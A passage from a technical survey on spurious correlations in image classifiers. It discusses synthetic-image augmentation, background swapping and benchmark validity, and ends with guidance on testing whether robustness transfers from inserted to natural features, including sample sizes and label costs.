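If the natural spurious feature is already known, a more direct remedy is to generate images of the missing combinations, such as waterbirds on land. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) showed in *From Fake to Real* that this can introduce a new spurious feature, namely whether an image is real or synthetic.

They illustrate the problem with Waterbirds. Suppose we fill up every group with generated images until it is as large as the largest, landbirds on land, with 3,498 images. Bird and background are then uncorrelated in the combined dataset, but its composition is as follows:

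| Background | Real landbirds | Real waterbirds | Synthetic landbirds | Synthetic waterbirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land | 3,498 | 56 | 0 | 3,442 |
| Water | 184 | 1,057 | 3,314 | 2,441 |

A classifier that used only the background would now be right half the time. But image generators leave traces that a network can detect. A classifier that uses both the background and these traces could follow the old rule on real images (land means landbird) and the opposite rule on synthetic ones. It would get 11,311 of the 13,992 training images right, or 81%, while ignoring the birds. On real test images, it would make the same predictions as a classifier that uses only the background, so it would get every minority image wrong.

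Adding images in other proportions doesn't solve the problem. Qraitem and colleagues prove that if one background is more common in one class and another background in another class, then every dataset made by adding synthetic images satisfies

$$P(Y \mid B, G) \neq P(Y),$$

where $Y$ is the class, $B$ the background and $G$ says whether the image is real or synthetic. The reason is simple. Additional images don't change the real ones, so background still predicts class among the images with $G = \text{real}$. This argument requires only that some correlation exists in the real data. It therefore also covers hair colour in CelebA, where women are the majority among both blond and non-blond people and the condition in the theorem fails.

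The theorem shows that the shortcut is available, but not that networks use it. For that, Qraitem and colleagues tested networks on SpuCo Animals, photographs of birds and dogs in different surroundings. They compared two ways of mixing real and synthetic images with their own remedy, which keeps the two apart:

1. Generate equal numbers of images for every group with a text-to-image model, using prompts that name the background and the class.
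2. Train a network on the synthetic images alone.
3. Continue training it on the real images alone, with ERM or a method such as Group DRO.

Neither stage contains both kinds of image, so telling them apart never helps. Averaged over several strengths of correlation, worst-group accuracy with ERM was:

| Training | Real test images | Synthetic test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real images only | 30.6% | – |
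| Mixed, every group filled to the same size | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| Mixed, with a balanced synthetic set added | 48.9% | 80.7% |
| Synthetic first, then real | 72.6% | 89.2% |

Mixing still worked much better than using no synthetic images, so the new shortcut removes only part of the benefit. The order of the stages also matters. Training on real images first gave 59.6%, and training on synthetic images alone gave 51.2%.

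One could also treat real and synthetic images as separate groups and apply a robustness method to the mixture. For the mixture with a balanced set added, this raised worst-group accuracy from 52.6% to 69.0%, averaged over SpuCo Animals and two face datasets. Two-stage training with plain ERM reached 70.3%.

With ERM in the last stage, the real training images don't need labels, but someone still has to name the spurious feature in the prompts. The generator must also follow the prompts, and generators sometimes fail on the unusual combinations of features that this method needs most. On one of the face collections, where the task was to recognize smiling and sex was the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without synthetic images, 69.6% with synthetic images that had the same bias as the real ones, and 82.3% with balanced synthetic images.

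Similar shortcuts can arise without an image generator. For example, every minority image in the in-context learner's grafted training sets is edited, so a network that could detect the editing could use it as a clue to the group. The bias amplifier of Ciranni and colleagues avoids this problem because it trains only on synthetic images.

### Replacing the background

Two methods from 2026 keep the real object and change only what surrounds it. The first, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trains a detector to separate foreground from background, fills the hole the object leaves, and pastes objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds. For Waterbirds, this required 287 images in which a person had labeled each patch as foreground or background. Filling the hole well isn't crucial, since scrambled pixels worked almost as well in many cases.

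The method needs no spurious-feature labels. To choose a background, the program picks a class at random and takes the background of a random image from that class. On Waterbirds, each bird therefore gets a water background with probability

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.5,$$

whatever its own class. The classifier trains only on pasted images, so traces of the pasting don't help it to predict the class.

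The method is most useful when the training data have no exceptions to the spurious correlation. The researchers removed the 240 minority images from Waterbirds and trained on the rest. Worst-group accuracy was 33.4% for ERM, 27.6% for Group DRO and 15.1% for deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer. Background swapping reached about 92%, 13.1 points above the next best method, which had received exact outlines of the birds. The best large pretrained model used without further training, a vision-language model, scored 70.6%, even with a prompt to ignore the background.

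With the minority images included, the lead over the next best method, deep feature reweighting (90.7%), shrank to just over 2 points. Group DRO reached only 82.2%, probably because the researchers used average accuracy to decide when to stop training.

However, Waterbirds is a very favourable test for this method because swapping backgrounds repeats the process that created the test images. When the method is applied to ordinary photographs, the pasted object doesn't match the light and shadows of its new background.

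Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, generate new backgrounds instead of reusing old ones. Pretrained models locate the object by its class name and outline it. An image generator then repaints everything else from prompts such as "lake", "mountain" or "forest", which gives four variants of each training image.

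Before training a classifier, they train the network to give variants of the same object similar embeddings. For two variants with embeddings $z_u$ and $z_v$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_u, z_v)/\tau)}{\sum_{n \neq u} \exp(\text{sim}(z_u, z_n)/\tau)},$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.2, and the sum covers all other images in the batch. The loss is low if $z_u$ is closer to $z_v$ than to the rest. Two variants of one bird have different backgrounds, while other birds in the batch may have similar ones, so matching images by background gives the wrong answer. The researchers then train the classifier with two passes of group-balanced ERM followed by Group DRO. Without the matching stage, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5% to 89.6%.

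They also tested the method on MetaShift and NICO++, two collections of photographs in which objects appear in different contexts. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the standard deviation over three runs:

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Best alternative | Generated backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 70.8 ± 0.5% | 91.6 ± 1.3% | 92.4 ± 0.4% | 92.5 ± 0.3% |
| MetaShift | 61.3 ± 3.4% | 67.1 ± 3.5% | 78.3 ± 1.6% | 81.7 ± 2.2% |
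| NICO++ | 74.9 ± 1.8% | 76.1 ± 1.5% | 87.3 ± 3.9% | 87.4 ± 3.8% |

The method's leads on Waterbirds and NICO++ are far too small to be meaningful. On MetaShift, it beat the best alternative by 3.4 points and Group DRO by almost 15, which is good evidence that varying the background helps with natural correlations.

The method doesn't save much labelling, though. The prompt provides the background label of each generated image, but the validation images are real. Yadav and colleagues list their method as using group labels in both training and validation, while the best alternative on each dataset used them only in validation.

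Both methods also require someone to know that the spurious feature is in the background. Neither would help with CelebA, where the hair and the cues to the person's sex are part of the same face, so no outline can separate them.

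## How to test a claim of transfer

Several of the methods above did best on test images that resembled their training images, and the in-context learner collapsed on Waterbirds-severe. Anyone who wants to know whether robustness to synthetic features carries over to natural ones can check it in five steps:

1. Test on natural correlations that differ in kind from the inserted ones.
2. Confirm that the embeddings contain the natural spurious feature and that ERM fails because of it.
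3. Compare with ERM, a method that needs no group labels, and Group DRO, all on the same data.
4. Vary the strength, type and number of spurious features.
5. Decide how to choose settings before looking at any natural test results.

### Choosing the test correlations

One could test a network trained to resist coloured squares on a square in a new place, then on noise, then on a pasted background, and finally on a natural feature such as the sex of the person in CelebA. Running all four tests shows where the robustness ends, but only the last tests whether it transfers to natural correlations.

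Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, ran five correction methods on both inserted and natural features, and their results help test whether inserted features can stand in for natural ones. The inserted features were the brightness of the background behind a red square and the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces. The natural ones were sex in CelebA, the colour cast that different hospitals give to tissue slides (Camelyon17), and the size of ovarian follicles, where the task is to judge maturity. For every feature except follicle size, they made one dataset in which both classes were skewed and one in which only one class was, each with 800 training images. Follicle size had a single dataset, so there were four datasets with inserted features and five with natural ones.

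The methods include Group DRO and last-layer retraining. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC find the direction in the embeddings that encodes the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalizes the network for responding to it. CFKD edits images until the network changes its answer, asks an unbiased teacher for the right label, and retrains on the edits that had fooled the network. The table shows how many points each method added to accuracy averaged equally over the groups, compared with the ERM network it started from:

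| Method | Average gain, inserted features | Average gain, natural features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CFKD | 30.6 | 10.4 |
| RR-ClArC | 22.8 | 7.4 |
| P-ClArC | 16.4 | 5.9 |
| Group DRO | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 3.0 | 5.1 |

The ranking is almost the same in both columns, but the gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from almost 28 points on the inserted features to about 5 on the natural ones. This is partly because the ERM networks started at 57% on the inserted features and 70% on the natural ones, which left less room for improvement on the natural ones. Each method also trained on the feature it was tested on, so these numbers don't measure transfer, but they suggest that a test on inserted features can identify a good method while greatly exaggerating its benefit.

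Testing on a single natural dataset isn't enough either. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, the best method on Waterbirds was instead LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of images.

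### Checking that there is something to resist

The linear probe and the ERM test used to check inserted features also work for natural ones, but either can mislead without the other.

Bell and colleagues built a dataset of animals and plants in which the class correlates with the region, Asia or Europe. A linear classifier on pretrained embeddings could not predict the region better than chance, so a network could hardly use region to predict the class. The accuracy of an ERM network still varied between groups, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, presumably because some groups are harder to classify. Raising the lowest group accuracy on this dataset would therefore not be evidence that a method reduces reliance on spurious features.

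To separate the two causes, they measure how much the worst group gains when training balances the groups:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_w \mid X_w, M_{\text{balanced}})}{P(Y_w \mid X_w, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

Here $X_w$ and $Y_w$ are the images and labels of the worst test group, $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is an ordinary network, and $M_{\text{balanced}}$ is the same network trained with balanced groups. If $K$ is well above zero, the correlation was a large part of the problem. In checks on altered datasets, strengthening the correlation raised $K$, and adding noise to the backgrounds of Waterbirds lowered it.

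| Dataset | $K$ | Spread of ERM accuracy over groups (standard deviation, points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 |

On ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet photographs grouped by background, accuracy is about the same for every group. NICO++ does have a worst group, but balancing the groups made the network fit it less well. Both are collections of ordinary photographs, and neither is a good test of resistance to spurious correlations. MetaShift is only a slightly better test, which weakens Yadav and colleagues' result on it, at least if they used the same version.

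That leaves CelebA and CheXpert as the most suitable natural tests in this list. Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because its binary gender labels come from an outside annotator and reinforce views that could harm non-binary people. Anyone who shares this objection would start with CheXpert, which contains X-rays.

These values of $K$ are for a ResNet-50 and don't carry over to other networks. DINOv2 represents the backgrounds in Waterbirds weakly, so its $K$ would probably be lower. Computing $K$ also requires group labels.

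Bell and colleagues also suggest using $K$ to choose a method, by taking the one that does best on the benchmark whose $K$ is closest to that of your own dataset. They report that this was the best of three strategies on five of eight datasets, counting a tie. But compared with using Group DRO everywhere, it raised worst-group accuracy by only about a third of a point on average, and on MetaShift it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. $K$ seems more useful for rejecting bad tests than for predicting which method will do best.

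### What to compare with

The simplest summary of a comparison is the share of the gap between ERM and Group DRO that the synthetic method closes:

$$\frac{A_{\text{synthetic}} - A_{\text{ERM}}}{A_{\text{Group DRO}} - A_{\text{ERM}}},$$

where $A$ is worst-group accuracy. A value of 0 means that the synthetic features added nothing to ordinary training, and 1 means that they replaced the labels completely.

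The ratio is only informative if the gap between Group DRO and ERM is large. The in-context learner with group labels has a high ratio of 2.4 on Waterbirds, but Group DRO was only 1.7 points ahead of ERM there. On Waterbirds-severe, the ratio is −4.8. It is therefore best to report the three accuracies along with the ratio.

The comparison should include a label-free method to show whether the synthetic features were necessary. For frozen embeddings, this can be a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes minutes to run. The comparison should also include a control that uses the same training procedure but inserts no synthetic features. The tests of the in-context learner lacked this control.

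Group DRO is also easy to run badly. Delzer and Bender applied it to ERM networks that had already mostly fitted their training images, with eight images in each minority group. On CelebA hair colour, it added 0.3 points of group-averaged accuracy when both classes were skewed and 1.0 when only one was. They had expected more and suspect that the low initial loss left it little to correct. Beating Group DRO under such conditions doesn't show that a method can replace labels. In a fair comparison, Group DRO is trained from the start, with the strong penalty on parameters it needs.

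"The same data" should cover everything a method learns from. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, CFKD received no group labels, but its teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the dataset. That teacher stands in for a human expert who would have to judge the edited images, so CFKD replaces group labelling with a different kind of labour.

### Strength, type and number of features

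Changing only how a feature is distributed can reverse a result. Delzer and Bender used the same tissue-slide task and colour cast in two settings. When both classes were skewed, RR-ClArC raised group-averaged accuracy from 55.3% to 81.3%. When only one class was skewed, accuracy went from 75.4% to 75.1% with RR-ClArC, and last-layer retraining performed best at 81.8%.

The type of spurious feature also matters. Joshi and colleagues used their SpuCoSun dataset to compare SPARE, which infers the groups, with balancing by true group labels. When the inserted objects all looked alike, worst-group accuracy was 66.3% with SPARE and 64.4% with balancing. With more varied objects, SPARE fell to 62.2% and balancing rose to 69.9%. A tester who had tried only uniform objects would have concluded that true group labels offered no advantage over inferred groups.

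*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on the number of spurious features. It tested whether a network that stops relying on one spurious feature starts relying more on another. In the paper's UrbanCars dataset, the task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture combines a car, a background and another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each independently match the car in 95% of images, so both match in 90.25%, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

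They measured how far accuracy drops, compared with the average on the usual mixture of images, when one or both features are unusual:

| Method | Labels used in training | Drop, unusual background | Drop, unusual object | Drop, both unusual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
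| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When Group DRO had labels for only one feature, it corrected for that feature but more than doubled the damage from the other. It reduced the damage from both only when it had labels for both.

Worst-group accuracy can rise while accuracy on a more common group falls. With background labels, accuracy on cars with two unusual features, the group on which the network does worst, rose from 28.4% to 39.5%. But accuracy on cars with only an unusual object fell from 86.4% to 69.1%, and these cars are 19 times as common in the training set. A test of transfer should therefore report the accuracy drop for each natural feature separately, before and after the synthetic training.

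Li and colleagues also found a natural spurious feature in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks learned to associate watermarks with cartons. To measure the effect, the researchers created ImageNet-W by adding a similar watermark to every image in the ImageNet validation set. The watermark reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%.

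They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images altered to discourage one feature at a time, by adding watermarks at random, changing textures or replacing backgrounds. This comes close to a direct test of transfer, because each network trained against one kind of alteration and they tested it on all three. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in points, when the test images change in each respect:

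| Altered in training | Watermark test | Texture test | Background test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 25.4 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark | 5.8 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture | 25.9 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background | 25.0 | 68.4 | 4.7 |

Training against watermarks removed most of the reliance on watermarks and left the other two drops nearly unchanged. Training against one alteration never changed the result for a different feature by much more than a point in either direction. Li and colleagues interpret the small increases as more cases in which correcting for one feature strengthens reliance on another. They also note that the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points after the texture or background training, compared with 30 points before. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so that difference is three images. The evidence that the training didn't transfer is much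 stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Only the last layer was trained, so training the whole network might give a different result.

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on ImageNet photographs with watermarks of varying font, size and position. The networks relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks. When both were present, accuracy on altered test images was between the results for each feature alone, so adding a second spurious feature doesn't always reduce accuracy. Joshi and colleagues included UrbanCars in a comparison of eight methods on five datasets and concluded that all eight methods perform worse as the number of groups grows. Delzer and Bender's recent comparison of methods examined only one feature at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when several are present.

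### Fixing model selection beforehand

Joshi and colleagues trained over 5,000 networks and found that poor settings, even from carefully chosen ranges, could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70%. Anyone who picks settings after seeing the test results can therefore produce almost any ranking of methods.

Small validation sets cause a similar problem without any bad intentions. Most of the validation sets that Delzer and Bender used had two images in each minority group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right half the time on a minority group gets both images right with a probability of 25%. If somebody tries ten such networks and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them looks perfect is

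$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\%.$$

Their results show this effect. On CelebA hair colour with one skewed class, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when applied after the network's first layer, but test accuracy was highest when it was applied after the sixth. On the follicle images, the version of P-ClArC they selected had a group-averaged accuracy of 76.6%. Another version, which differed only in how it computed the direction to remove, would have reached 81.1%. That 4.5-point difference is slightly larger than P-ClArC's whole gain over ERM, which was 4.1 points.

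A tester should write down in advance which settings each method may try, how many combinations and random seeds to run, and which score to select by. Joshi and colleagues' protocol is a reasonable model. For each method, they draw 16 combinations at random, keep the three with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and run each with three seeds.

That protocol uses natural group labels, which is fine for Group DRO but not for a method that is supposed to work without them, since several such methods perform worse than ERM when they aren't tuned with group labels. The tester should choose the synthetic method's settings by its accuracy on inserted features it hasn't trained on. If finding good settings requires natural labels, the tester should include them in the method's labeling cost.

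### How many natural labels the test needs

Even a method that trains and tunes without natural labels needs some for the final test. Suppose the true accuracy on a group is $p = 90\%$, and we want an estimate within $e = 5$ points with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.09}{0.0025} \approx 138,$$

or about 140 images of that group. If the group makes up 1.17% of the data, like the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, finding 140 of them by random screening takes about

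$$\frac{140}{0.0117} \approx 12{,}000$$

images. At 10 cents and 45 seconds per judgment, that is $1,200 and 150 hours of work. If class labels already show which images are of waterbirds, checking about 2,800 of those is enough.

A margin of 5 points is wide, and claims about smaller differences need more images. If two methods disagree on 10% of the images in a group, we need about 150 images to measure the difference between them to within 5 points, and about 3,800 to measure it to within 1 point, so a one-point lead on a rare group is seldom good evidence that one method is better.

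Taking the minimum over groups also biases the estimate downward. If four groups each have a true accuracy of 90% and we test 140 images from each, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 87.4% by chance alone. The bias grows with the number of groups, so worst-group accuracies from datasets with 4 and 16 groups aren't directly comparable.

Looking for minority images among the errors of an ERM network, as JTT does, is a good way to find training examples but a bad way to build a test set. ERM would score 0% on such a test set by construction, so any other method would look like an improvement.

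A test doesn't need these labels if a program can imitate the natural feature. ImageNet-W needed none, because a script stamped the watermark on every validation image and the class labels already existed. Imitation works for watermarks and perhaps for scanner noise. A chest drain is much harder to imitate because it has to follow a plausible path through the body, and a person's sex is harder still.

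### Labels, synthetic features, or both

For a single dataset with a known spurious feature, testing takes so many labels that there is much less reason to avoid them in training. Finding 140 blond men for a CelebA test set would mean labelling about 16,400 randomly chosen images. Nam and colleagues needed only 993 labelled images, about 6% as many, to train and tune a network that reached 86.7% accuracy on that group.

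Buying labels is therefore the better choice when somebody can name the feature and the data contain exceptions to the correlation. Those labels should go to images the network hasn't trained on. Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on eight images per group from the original training set and gained 3.4 points on average. The networks had usually fitted those images already, so there was little left to learn from them. On the follicle images, with 93 per group and a network that still got some of them wrong, the gain was 10.2 points.

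Inserting features makes more sense when no training image breaks the correlation, as with the chest drains, because labels can't supply the missing images. Insertion also costs less than labeling when a program can copy the natural feature closely, as it could with the watermarks in ImageNet. When nobody knows what the natural feature is, training on inserted features costs little but gives no assurance that the model will resist the natural one, since the ImageNet results give little reason to expect that resisting one kind of feature will help with another.

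Combining the two works best when there are several known features. Li and colleagues did this with Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, such as a swapped background or object. A small classifier predicts which alteration a new image resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, accuracy dropped by 2.1 points with an unusual background, 2.7 with an unusual object and 5.9 with both. These drops were all smaller than those of Group DRO with complete labels. The training images needed no spurious-feature labels, but the researchers used group labels on the validation images to decide when to stop training.

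UrbanCars makes this method look better than it is, because the method swaps backgrounds and objects in much the same way that the dataset's images were built. ImageNet is a harder test, and there the ensemble reduced the drop from 25.4 to 6.2 points for watermarks, from 69.4 to 61.0 for textures and from 5.2 to 3.8 for backgrounds. Someone had to identify all three features first. Once the features are known, it is sensible to use programs to alter the training images and spend the labeling budget on validation and test images from the rarest groups.
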